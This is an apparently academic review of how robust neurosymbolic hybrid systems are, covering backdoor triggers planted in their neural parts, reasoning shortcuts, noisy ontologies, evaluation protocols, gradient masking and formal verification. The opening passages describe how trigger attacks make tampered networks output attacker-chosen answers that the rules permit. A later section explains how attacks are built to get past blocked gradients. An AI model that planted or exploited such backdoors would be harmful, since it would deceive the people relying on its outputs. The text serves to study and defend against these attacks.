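The addition result is the most interesting because 9 is a possible sum for every known number. The plain network's final layers receive both the known number and the image, so they can learn to output 9 whenever the trigger appears. In the hybrid, the part that processes the image never receives the known number, so it can't adjust the digit to make the sum 9. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from keeping trusted information separate from the tampered network.

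The two zeros are less impressive because a plain network with a list of permitted outputs would also block impossible outputs, such as a product of 13 or an instruction to go forward and stop at the same time. Corallo and colleagues don't test that simpler defence.

In the clothing task, the system identifies a garment from an image and is told a second item that the garment must go with. The rules require the two to suit the same season and to be worn on different parts of the body. A bag goes with anything except another bag. Corallo and colleagues broke down the results for bags and T-shirts by the second item. One attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time wherever the rules allowed the attacker's answer, and never where they forbade it. Reachability also depends on how common each item is. If all ten were equally common, it would be 0.9 for a bag and 0.4 for a T-shirt, but with the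 frequencies in the test it was 0.81 for a bag and 0.61 for a T-shirt.

In the driving task, the rules have no trusted context to check the network's output against. The network extracts 21 yes-or-no concepts from a single image of a traffic scene, and a trigger in the image could make all of them wrong. The rules then allow any action that would be legitimate in some scene, even if it is wrong for the actual one. DeepProbLog gave almost no protection against a trigger for "go forward", which is presumably the most dangerous action to trigger.

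Protection is also weak when the attacker will accept any wrong answer. The three attacks then succeeded 83% to 93% of the time against the hybrid and 56% to 98% of the time against the plain network, and two of the three succeeded more often against the hybrid. In the driving task, there was practically no difference between the two systems. The hybrid did help in the clothing task, where attacks succeeded 74% to 78% of the time against it, compared with 98% or more against the plain network.

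Multiplication was the exception, with the attack succeeding 1%, 13% and 52% of the time against the hybrid and 80% to 91% of the time against the plain network. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible products, which makes a pattern that fits the rules harder to find. The tampered hybrid's sums tended to come out one too high, which happens if the network reads every digit as the next one up, but no misreading of a digit raises every product by one.

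The network inside the hybrid learned to recognise the trigger at least as readily as the plain network did, so the program only limited the trigger's effect. This suggests that designers can reduce the risk by computing the reachability of each dangerous output before training, then adding trusted information that lowers it. If a sign reader may output "120" only on motorways, and a reliable map places 5% of the signs it reads there, a trigger could produce "120" for at most 5% of signs. Somebody would have to maintain the map and protect it from attackers. The evidence so far covers one framework and tasks with one image. Corallo and colleagues also expect that an attacker who could tamper with concept labels as well as answers might get past the rules.

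### Right answers from wrong concepts

A hybrid can also learn the wrong concepts without any attacker. The training data usually include the right answers but not the right concepts, so the network can learn any concepts that lead to those answers. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the hybrid reaches the right answers through concepts whose meanings differ from those intended in the rules.

To define this formally, let $g$ be the true concepts in an image and $\beta(g)$ the answer that the rules derive from them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes what the network has learned as a map $\alpha$ from true concepts to reported ones. The system gets every training answer right if

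$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

If this holds but $\alpha(g) \ne g$ for some of those $g$, the map is a reasoning shortcut. Training on answers can't rule it out because, as *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) points out, a shortcut fits those answers exactly as well as the intended concepts do.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) illustrates the problem with an addition task in which a network swaps 1 and 2. A similar case is small enough to check by hand. Suppose one network reads digits from 0 to 3, a program adds two of them, and the training data contain only four pairs:

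| Training pair | Sum | What the sum requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | The network reads 0 as 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | The network reads 3 as 3 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | Nothing new |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | The readings of 1 and 2 add up to 3 |

There are $4^4 = 256$ ways to assign a reading to each digit, and four of them satisfy the table. In the intended one, the network reads 1 and 2 correctly. In the other three, which are shortcuts, it swaps 1 and 2, reads them as 0 and 3, or reads them as 3 and 0. If the network swaps 1 and 2 and the four pairs are equally common, clean accuracy is 100% while concept accuracy is 75%. The system then answers 4 when shown two 1s, because it reads each 1 as a 2.

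Adding the pair 1 and 1, with the sum 2, to the training data removes all three shortcuts, but adding more examples of the original four pairs removes none, however many are added. In other tasks, shortcuts can remain even when the training data includes every combination. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the example of a rule that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two handwritten bits is 1. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every answer right, because flipping both bits never changes whether they differ.

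The driving version is more worrying. A rule requires the car to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and a network learns to label both as "red light". The car still stops whenever it should. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* then adds an exception to show how a shortcut that did no harm under the old rule can become catastrophic. The exception allows the car to proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. The network labels a pedestrian as a red light, so the program finds no pedestrian and the car drives on.

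This weakens one of the main attractions of a fixed program, that people can edit the rules without retraining the network. It also weakens formal verification. A proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true doesn't guarantee that the car will stop if the network doesn't output "pedestrian" when somebody steps into the road. A shortcut doesn't lower ordinary test accuracy, so a designer who tests only familiar combinations under the original rules can miss it, even if the tests include blurred images.

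Shortcuts can take an even simpler form when rules provide most of the supervision, as with a penalty on unlabelled images. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes networks that satisfy constraints trivially. A network that never reports a stop sign satisfies the rule "If it is a stop sign, it is octagonal" on every image, so its rule penalty is zero even though it has learned nothing about octagons.

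#### Measuring shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues built a test suite called rsbench to expose these failures. It has eight tasks covering arithmetic, logic and driving, and most come with a generator that produces new combinations for testing. In the two driving tasks, a system must choose among four actions based on about 20 related concepts. The suite scores concepts separately from answers, for both purely neural models and hybrids. They conclude that getting either kind of model to learn good concepts is far from a solved problem.

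One of their tools, countrss, uses automated reasoning to count the possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. Like the hand count in the table above, it counts the maps from true to reported concepts that would get every training answer right. A count of zero is valuable because *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) proves, under some assumptions, that if no such one-to-one or many-to-one map exists apart from the intended solution, every model that fits the data best has the intended concepts. The proof also covers systems that learn their final rules from data. If the count is large, the training answers don't rule out shortcuts, though training may still not find one.

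In practice, training does find them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports results for standard DeepProbLog on two rsbench tasks. In one, the system adds digits, and the digits in each training pair are both even or both odd. In the other, it decides whether sets of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. F1 falls when a system misses a concept or reports it falsely. Averaged over the concepts, DeepProbLog's F1 was 4% on the digits and 25% on the shapes.

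#### Remedies and their costs

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, labelling the concepts is the only general remedy that is certain to work. It also takes the most work, since somebody may have to mark 20 concepts in every driving image. The remedies below need fewer concept labels or none, and the digit example shows how much each can achieve.

| Remedy | Shortcuts left in the digit example | Cost |
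|---|---|---|
| Label one image of a 1 and make the network read all 1s alike | None | Concept labels, and a network that generalises from few of them |
| Also train on the first digit minus the second | None | A second set of answers and rules |
| Require a second network to rebuild each image from its concept | One, the swap of 1 and 2 | An extra network to train |
| Train several networks that disagree where they can | All three, but users learn that 1 and 2 are uncertain | Several networks to train and run |

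Rebuilding the image prevents a network from giving two different digits the same name, because the name alone would no longer show which digit to draw. It can't prevent the network from swapping digits' names, because each digit still has its own name. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* likewise finds, more generally, that reconstruction can be insufficient.

Training several networks doesn't correct the concepts they learn, but it can reveal which ones are unreliable. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proves that, for hybrids like DeepProbLog, any mixture of solutions that fit the data perfectly also fits perfectly. A system can therefore be uncertain about a concept without losing accuracy on the answers. If one network classifies an image as 1 and another as 2, a designer knows to have such images labelled first.

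The most striking result so far comes from the prototypes in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A prototype is a reference point for a concept, here based on a labelled example, and the network assigns a new image to the concept whose prototype it most resembles. With one labelled example per concept, F1 rose from 4% to 96% on the digits and from 25% to 94% on the coloured shapes. The method's theory assumes that images of the same concept cluster in the network's internal representation. This assumption is more plausible for handwritten digits than for pedestrians at night, and a corruption could push an image towards the wrong cluster.

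A designer can sometimes remove a shortcut by changing the architecture. If a single network receives both digits at once, it can report them in the wrong order and still get every sum right. Processing each digit separately prevents this, but separating the objects in a street scene is much harder. Changing to a different kind of hybrid doesn't solve the problem by itself, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists finding effective remedies that don't need much labelling as an open problem. For now, anyone who claims that a hybrid is robust because of its rules should at least report concept accuracy on a labelled sample.

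### Errors in the knowledge

So far the rules and facts have been correct, but in *NSORN*, Loesch, Singh and colleagues tested what happens when some of the facts are false. They used small ontologies about pizzas, families and a university. Ordinary reasoning software first worked out everything that follows from the version of each ontology without false facts. The systems under test then had to recover those conclusions, which were either memberships (this pizza is vegetarian) or relations (Alice is Bob's sister).

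The benchmark adds three types of noise to the facts:

- Logical noise contradicts the ontology, for instance by listing a person as both a man and a woman when the axioms make those classes exclusive.
- Random noise replaces one of the two entities in a true fact with an arbitrary one.
- Statistical noise adds facts that a neural network considers very improbable, to imitate the mistakes of automated tools that build knowledge graphs.

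Loesch and colleagues tested two neurosymbolic systems. OWL2Vec* turns an ontology into vectors by taking random walks through it and treating them like sentences, and Box2EL represents classes and relations as boxes in a geometric space. The purely neural comparison was R-GCN, a network that learns from each entity's neighbours in the graph. Each system ranks the candidate answers. If the right answer to question $i$ has rank $r_i$, the score over $n$ questions is the mean reciprocal rank,

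$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table shows the score on clean data, followed by the score after the researchers added as many contradictory facts as there were original ones.

| Ontology and task | OWL2Vec* | Box2EL | R-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, membership | 0.562 → 0.417 | 0.299 → 0.208 | 0.323 → 0.333 |
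| Family, relations | 0.040 → 0.031 | 0.018 → 0.001 | 0.040 → 0.031 |
| Pizza (100 individuals), membership | 0.279 → 0.040 | 0.114 → 0.036 | 0.270 → 0.324 |
| Pizza (100 individuals), relations | 0.281 → 0.004 | 0.063 → 0.001 | 0.067 → 0.071 |
| University, membership | 0.280 → 0.154 | 0.175 → 0.061 | 0.252 → 0.252 |
| University, relations | 0.701 → 0.661 | 0.216 → 0.003 | 0.435 → 0.150 |

A larger pizza ontology gave almost the same results as the small one. Random noise usually did less damage. It lowered OWL2Vec*'s membership score to 0.200 and R-GCN's to 0.226 on the small pizza ontology. Statistical noise hurt OWL2Vec* most on family memberships, where its score fell from 0.562 to 0.166 while R-GCN's rose from 0.323 to 0.370. That comparison isn't independent, because Loesch and colleagues generated the statistical noise with an R-GCN.

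The researchers conclude that R-GCN was consistently the most robust of the three, but in the last row it lost 66% of its score while OWL2Vec* lost 6%. The drop in membership scores may also be an artifact of the test. The test set included the false facts, and the scores fall as if each one counted as an answer to be ranked highly. On the small pizza ontology, OWL2Vec* put 98% of memberships in its top ten on clean data. As logical noise rose in four equal steps, this fell to 32.5%, 19.4%, 14.0% and 10.8%, almost exactly a third, a fifth, a seventh and a ninth of the original. The scores would follow this pattern if OWL2Vec* ranked the true facts as well as before and kept every false one out of its top ten, and if each step added two false memberships for every true one.

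If this is right, OWL2Vec* lost points for rejecting false memberships. R-GCN's share in the top ten barely moved, from 77.8% to 75.6%, so it would have ranked false memberships about as highly as true ones, which is the opposite of robustness. But the explanation can't account for the collapse in pizza relations. Relations make up 89% of that test set, so doubling its size could roughly halve the score but not divide it by 70. Scoring the original facts separately from the added ones would show whether the explanation is right.

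The benchmark is also limited in scope, as a reviewer pointed out, and Loesch and colleagues responded by presenting it as a first step. The systems learned from clean facts and encountered noise only in testing. Neither OWL2Vec* nor Box2EL applies explicit rules to reach its answers, so their scores are weak evidence about hybrids that run a program or a consistency check. The benchmark adds noise only to the facts, so it doesn't test false axioms, which can damage many more answers.

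The right remedy depends on the type of error. Reasoning software can find contradictory facts before a system goes into use, but a person or a second source has to decide which of them is false. If a false fact contradicts nothing, such as the wrong topping on a pizza, someone has to check it against an outside source. Designers can record where and when each axiom applies, then test the system with some axioms deliberately changed. This work takes expert time for every new country or regulation, whereas a purely learned system needs new training data.

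## Setting up a fair comparison

A hybrid usually differs from its baseline in more than its rules. It may also have extra labels, extra detectors or more careful tuning, and any of these could explain a better score on changed data. The protocol below separates these causes. Several steps adapt advice from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote for people who test defences against attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item.

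| Step | Reason | How to tell that someone skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before training, write down the change, its strength and the right answers after it | A tester who decides later can pick a change that suits the hybrid | The paper names no change, or reports only some of the changes it tested |
| 2. Choose all settings on separate validation data and keep them for every test | Tuning on the test data inflates the score | The best setting differs from one test to the next |
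| 3. Train several baselines with the same data and effort | Extra labels or detectors may account for the gain | The only baseline is an untreated network |
| 4. Repeat the test with damaged rules | The content of the rules may not matter | Every version of the hybrid has the correct rules |
| 5. Score answers, concepts and refusals on clean and changed data | A single number can favour the weaker system | A percentage loss appears without the accuracies behind it |
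| 6. If the claim covers attacks, attack the complete system | An attack on one part misses failures of the whole | Accuracy stays high however large the attacker's budget |
| 7. Repeat the training and estimate the uncertainty | A small lead may be luck | Each system has one score and no range |
| 8. Publish the code, the trained models and the answer to every test item | Other people can then check the result | Nobody can tell which items each system got wrong |

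The last step saves a lot of work. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who re-examined a set of published defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security.

### Baselines that isolate the rules

A matched baseline is a purely learned system with the same network, data and training effort as the hybrid. Effort includes tuning, so a designer who tries 50 settings for the hybrid should try about 50 for the baseline. The baseline should also receive the same list of permitted answers as the hybrid and any side information the hybrid gets, such as the known number in the arithmetic tasks of Corallo and colleagues.

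If the hybrid learns from concept labels, another baseline should learn from them too. The simplest way is to give the plain network extra outputs for shape, colour and symbol, train it on all the labels, and use only its prediction of the sign type. A further baseline keeps the hybrid's detectors but combines their outputs with a learned layer instead of rules. Gürel and colleagues don't report this comparison for their road-sign system. The hybrid should also be compared with the best way of improving robustness without rules, usually data augmentation or adversarial training.

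Here are some invented results for signs with stickers on them:

| System | Accuracy with stickers |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 55% |
| Same network, also trained on concept labels | 61% |
| Concept detectors joined by a learned layer | 68% |
| Concept detectors joined by rules (the hybrid) | 70% |
| Plain network with adversarial training | 72% |

Comparing only the hybrid with the plain network would show a gain of 15 points. The concept labels account for 6 of these points, the separate detectors for 7, and the rules for 2. Adversarial training does better than the hybrid and needs no concept labels. The hybrid could still be worth building if adversarial training improves it too, so the tester should also apply this training to the hybrid and to the version with the learned layer.

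### Damaging the rules on purpose

Suppose that, after training, a designer swaps two shapes in the small traffic-sign ontology, so that it describes stop signs as round and speed-limit signs as octagonal. Accuracy on those signs should drop sharply. If accuracy barely changes, the system is reaching its answers without the rules.

Swapping the shapes before training can give a misleading result, because the swap may only rename the concepts. A network that learns only from the final answers can output "round" for every octagon and "octagonal" for every circle, leaving the system as accurate as before. A more thorough shuffle gives each type of sign a random combination of shape, colour and symbol, so that signs no longer share the properties they share in reality. If a hybrid trained with these random descriptions is as robust as the original, its robustness comes from having several overlapping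 outputs to compare, not from facts about road signs.

To test incomplete knowledge, the designer can delete a quarter, half and three quarters of the rules at random. Each level of deletion needs several random draws because some rules matter much more than others. To test wrong knowledge, the designer can introduce plausible mistakes, such as giving an American speed-limit sign the German shape, and score the affected signs separately. An average over all signs would hide the damage if only a few signs depend on the false rule.

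*An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques* (Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues, 2024) suggests how much the quality of rules can matter. The researchers damaged the training data for networks that take in rules during construction or training. One method, KBANN, builds the whole network out of the rules. For a dataset of 3,190 gene sequences in three classes, the available rules were good at recognising only one class. When the researchers deleted training examples, KBANN's accuracy fell rapidly once 60% of them were gone. They attributed this to the combination of poor rules and missing data.

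When Rafanelli and colleagues randomly changed the training labels instead, KBANN kept nearly 70% accuracy with 90% of the labels changed, while the other networks fell to about 20%. The same rules therefore appear to have hurt KBANN in one test and helped it in the other. A plausible guess is that KBANN relies on its rules so heavily that neither good nor bad labels affect it much, but they didn't test this by running KBANN with better or shuffled rules on the same sequences.

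### Scores that a weak system can't win

The formula for relative loss is

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under change}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

Richards and colleagues use this formula for both corruptions and attacks. It is easy to misread, as these constructed figures for a task with ten classes show:

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on blurred images | Relative loss |
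|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 90% | 63% | 30% |
| Hybrid | 75% | 57% | 24% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The hybrid has the smaller relative loss, but it gives fewer right answers on both clean and blurred images, so nobody has a reason to prefer it. Guessing has no relative loss. Relative loss is still useful for comparing systems with similar clean accuracy, and readers can see the problem immediately if both accuracies appear beside it.

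Concept accuracy also needs to be measured on both clean and changed data. If blur lowers concept accuracy but the answers stay correct, the rules or the overlap between concepts may be correcting errors. If the system already reached correct answers from wrong concepts on clean images, a reasoning shortcut is more likely. Rare concepts need separate scores, because if pedestrians appear in 5% of images, a network that never reports one is still right about "pedestrian" 95% of the time.

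If a hybrid can refuse to answer, its accuracy should be reported with its refusal rate. A hybrid that refuses 20% of foggy images and gets 90% of the rest right has correctly answered 72% of all the images. A plain network that answers every time and is right on 75% gives more correct answers, but looks worse when compared with the 90%. A fair comparison lets the plain network also refuse the 20% of images on which it is least confident.

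#### Quality and stability

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used two scores in *ControlledShifts* so that a weak system couldn't pass as a robust one. They tested learned systems that predict how road users will move. They held back 15% of about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes for testing and trained the systems on the rest. They did this three times, each time holding back scenes with a different unusual property: many irrelevant road users (whom they then deleted), a high safety risk, or an unusual road layout.

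Both scores compare a predictor $p$ with a reference $r$. If $e$ is an error, such as the distance in metres between the predicted and actual final positions, then

$$\text{score} = \text{average over error measures of } \sqrt{\frac{e_r^{\,\text{seen}}}{e_p^{\,\text{seen}}} \times \frac{e_r^{\,\text{unseen}}}{e_p^{\,\text{unseen}}}}$$

"Seen" refers to scenes like those in training and "unseen" to the ones held back. A score above 1 means that the predictor has smaller errors than the reference overall. For quality, the reference is a naive predictor that has no map and no information about other road users. For stability, the reference is the same predictor trained and tested on a random split of the scenes, with no deliberate shift. Averaging the published scores over the three shifts gives these results:

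| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |

The naive predictor is the most stable and by far the least accurate. A ranking by stability alone would put it first.

The stability score is flawed because it includes the seen scenes, which are easier when the risky scenes are held back from training. In that setup, Wayformer's error in the final position was 2.11 metres on the seen scenes, compared with 2.31 on the random split. Its error rose to 2.36 metres on the risky scenes, 11% more than on the seen ones, yet its stability score for that shift was 1.03. Reporting results on the unseen scenes separately would avoid this problem.

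None of the five predictors is a hybrid, but a tester can calculate a hybrid's quality score by using the matched baseline as the reference. In the constructed blur example, the plain network's error rates are 10% and 37%, and the hybrid's are 25% and 43%. The hybrid's quality score is $\sqrt{(10/25) \times (37/43)} \approx 0.59$, so ranking by this score correctly places the hybrid below the plain network.

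#### A metric for injected knowledge

Rafanelli and colleagues propose a score for a different kind of change, damage to the training data. They delete examples, add noise or change labels, then train the network again. Let $m_i$ be the size of the $i$-th change, $A_i$ the accuracy after training on the changed data and $A_0$ the accuracy after training on the original data. Then

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \, \frac{A_i}{A_0}, \qquad \text{robustness gain} = \frac{\text{robustness with rules}}{\text{robustness without rules}}$$

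A gain above 1 is supposed to mean that the rules made the network more robust. The size $m_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The researchers calculate it as if the data in each class were normally distributed.

The ratio $A_i/A_0$ is one minus the relative loss, so this score can also favour a weaker system. Multiplying by $m_i$ causes a further problem, because the largest changes dominate the sum. Take two changes of size 0.1 and 2. A plain network keeps 95% of its accuracy after the small change and 50% after the large one, while a network with rules keeps 80% and 55%. The robustness gain is

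$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.80 + 2 \times 0.55}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 0.50} = \frac{1.18}{1.095} \approx 1.08$$

The network with rules scores better even though it loses four times as much accuracy after the small change, which is probably the more common kind in practice.

The formula also measures $A_i$ on the changed data, although the paper's graphs show accuracy on a test set. Anyone who uses the metric should measure accuracy on an unchanged test set, because otherwise a network would score higher by reproducing false labels.

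The 27 published gains cover three methods, three data sets and three kinds of damage. Thirteen are above 1, and 20 are within 2% of 1. The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times and tested whether average accuracy differed from that of the network without rules. It differed significantly in 5 of the 27 cases, one of which was KBANN's poor result with deleted gene sequences. KILL, which uses a rule penalty during training, scored a gain of 1.17 on census data with changed labels, but the difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.74). The metric therefore works best as a supplement to the accuracies. It also doesn't measure how a trained system copes with a foggy image or a sticker, the kind of problem most claims about hybrids concern.

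### Attacking the whole system

Random testing can miss a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack searches for failures directly, so it gives information about the worst case even when nobody expects a real attacker.

The tester first states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, which for a hybrid includes the rules. The attacker's goals should include causing wrong answers that the rules permit, because almost any hybrid would look safe in a test limited to forbidden answers.

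An attack on the main classifier alone doesn't target the octagon detector, so the rules can still correct the answer. A real attacker would look for an image that makes the final answer wrong. Finding one is straightforward in DeepProbLog and Scallop, because the program consists of additions and multiplications, which have derivatives. An attacker can use the same derivatives that train the digit network to find which digit probability to lower. Richards and colleagues attacked their Scallop systems this way.

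#### When a symbolic step blocks the gradient

Most strong attacks use gradients. They compute how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, move every pixel a little in the harmful direction and repeat. Many symbolic steps make this calculation fail. Suppose a rule applies whenever the probability of "octagon" is above 0.5, and the detector gives 0.8. A tiny change to the image might lower this to 0.799, but the rule still applies and the output stays the same. The gradient is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged. The system then seems perfectly robust, even if a slightly larger change would lower the probability to 0.49 and reverse the answer.

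Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that were said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model, and found that seven relied on it. It can happen without a symbolic step. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks that read marks on ballot papers, and some made such confident predictions that limited numerical precision rounded their gradients to zero. Changing the attack's objective overcame this. Hybrids that multiply many small probabilities could plausibly have the same rounding problem.

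A tester can get around a blocked step by replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, while still using the real step to check whether the attack worked. For the octagon rule, a steep S-shaped curve centred on 0.5 would do. Another option is an attack that needs no gradients and only observes how the output changes over many trials. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both, and they list several results that should make a tester suspicious:

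- Accuracy under attack doesn't fall as the budget grows, or stays above guessing when the attacker can change the image almost without limit.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them.
- Doubling the number of steps makes the attack noticeably more successful, so the original attack stopped too early.
- An attack designed for the complete system does less damage than a simpler one.

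The road-sign system of Gürel and colleagues is an example of the last of these. The hybrid built around the plain network classified 76.2% of images correctly when the attack used an imitation of the whole system, but only 71.8% when the attack targeted the main classifier alone. The attack meant for the whole system was evidently weak, and a better one could push the hybrid's accuracy well below both figures.

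A defence that passes such checks may still be blocking gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) looked at defences that add random noise inside a network. Other researchers had begun to treat five common symptoms of blocked gradients as a sufficient test, but Popovic and colleagues argue that the symptoms don't cover every case.

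Results from several attacks should be combined item by item. If two attacks each leave 70% of answers right but cause errors on completely different images, an attacker who can try both leaves only 40% right. Reporting the lower of the two averages would still give 70%.

### Allowing for chance

Suppose a hybrid gets 62% of blurred images right and its matched baseline gets 59%, each on its own independent sample of $n$ images. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from sample to sample, is

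$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{n} + \frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{n}}$$

With 1,000 images per system, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the 3-point lead is about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in six. With 10,000 images per system, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the lead is about 4.3 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

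Testing both systems on the same images usually gives a clearer result, because the tester can ignore the images on which they agree. Let $h$ be the number that only the hybrid gets right and $b$ the number that only the baseline gets right. If the systems are equally good, $h$ and $b$ should be about equal, and McNemar's test measures the imbalance by

$$z = \frac{h - b}{\sqrt{h + b}}$$

Suppose both systems get 560 of 1,000 images right, the hybrid alone gets another 60 right, and the baseline alone another 30. The scores are again 62% and 59%, but now $z = 30/\sqrt{90} \approx 3.2$, strong evidence of a difference. If the systems disagreed more often, with $h = 180$ and $b = 150$, the scores wouldn't change, but $z$ would be only 1.7. Readers can't calculate $z$ from the two percentages, which is one reason to publish every answer.

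Testing a system on 1,000 photographs, each altered by 15 different corruptions, gives 15,000 scores from only 1,000 independent photographs. Treating the scores as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is. A simple remedy is to average each system's scores across the altered copies of each photograph before comparing the systems.

These calculations only establish whether two particular trained systems differ. Training involves chance too, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the same design can come out better or worse on another run. Imagine five training runs of each design, all tested on the same large set of blurred images:

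| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 62% | 65% | 58% | 63% | 62% | 62% |
| Baseline | 59% | 62% | 56% | 61% | 57% | 59% |

The standard error of the difference between the averages is 1.6 points, mostly because the runs vary. The lead is therefore 1.9 standard errors, which is weak evidence with so few runs. The evidence would improve with more runs, but hardly at all with more test images. Using the same random sample of training data for both runs in each numbered pair would also help, because the tester could then compare the designs pair by pair. The leads of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 5 points would then be consistent enough to be convincing.

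Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor once per shift and attributed all the differences to the shift. With only one run, part of a difference may come from the training instead, so the small gap in stability between SceneTransformer (0.97) and Wayformer (0.95) may mean nothing.

Testing many changes also makes chance findings more likely. If 27 comparisons had no real effect, we would still expect one or two to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Naming the most important comparison in advance prevents a tester from building the paper around whichever one happened to succeed.

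### What a formal proof covers

A proof of certified robustness, also called formal verification, removes the doubt about whether an attack was strong enough. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, certify hybrids in which networks supply probabilities to fixed rules. For an image $x$ and an answer $y$, they look for

$$\min_{x'} P(y \mid x') \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{x'} P(y \mid x'), \qquad \text{over all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

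In their driving example, one network reports whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake for either. If $r$ and $c$ are the probabilities of a red light and a car in front, and $b$ and $a$ those of braking and accelerating, the probability that the outputs obey the rule is

$$P = b + a(1-r)(1-c)$$

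With $b = 0.7$, $a = 0.3$, $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.8$, this is 0.724. The method certifies an image if it can prove that $P$ stays above 0.5 for every permitted change.

The proof follows ranges of values through the system. Suppose the permitted changes could move $b$ between 0.6 and 0.8, $a$ between 0.2 and 0.4, $r$ between 0.5 and 0.7, and $c$ between 0.7 and 0.9. Putting the least favourable value of each into the formula gives $0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.606$, so the image passes. This limit is slightly too low because braking and accelerating must add up to 1. When $b$ is 0.6, $a$ must be 0.4, so the true minimum is 0.612. Such errors never cause a false pass, but they build up through the layers of a network, so a proof can fail even when no harmful change exists.

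Exact limits take far more computation. Each network output can be at either end of its range, so $n$ outputs give $2^n$ combinations to check in the worst case. Manginas and colleagues compared their method with one that follows ranges through the network but computes exact limits for the rules. On sums of handwritten digits with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the exact method verified nothing within 72 hours once there were five digits. An older tool that gives exact results for networks took 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone. Manginas and colleagues' faster method lost little precision. For five digits and $\epsilon = 0.001$, it certified 76.7% of sums, compared with 78.3% for the exact method.

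The certified share was 90.6% for two digits. If each digit has to be safe on its own, the share per digit is about 95.2%, and the share for five digits should be 78%, which is nearly identical to the exact method's result. The rules of addition evidently add no protection here, as expected, since misreading any one digit changes the sum.

The driving test used two six-layer networks and frames from dashboard cameras, and each proof took about 0.09 seconds. The certified share falls quickly as the permitted change grows:

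| Largest permitted change to a pixel ($\epsilon$) | Frames certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step on the 0–255 scale is about 0.004. The largest change in the table is about a quarter of a step, too small for an ordinary image file to record. Attack tests commonly allow changes of up to 8 steps, about 31 times as large. Manginas and colleagues expect certified training, which makes a network easier to verify, to extend the proofs to much larger changes.

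*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or expensive computation. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that a proof gives no useful information about robustness outside the certified perturbation budget. A proof also covers only the images that were checked, so certifying 83% of test frames guarantees nothing about the next frame the camera records.

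The driving proof has a more serious limitation, which is that it checks whether the outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. Suppose a change makes the first network miss a red light, so that $r = c = 0.05$, and makes the second choose to accelerate with probability 0.95. The formula gives $P = 0.91$, so the outputs obey the rule even though the car drives through the light. In the digit test, the researchers verified the probability of the correct sum. A designer could get the same assurance for a car by proving that the probability of braking stays above 0.5 on frames that a person has labelled "red light".

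## Matched comparisons on images and speech

Richards and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory come closer to a matched comparison than most researchers do. They built two versions of each system on the same image- or sound-processing layers. The plain network uses more learned layers to turn the output of those layers into an answer, while the hybrid uses a Scallop program that considers the $k$ most probable proofs of each answer.

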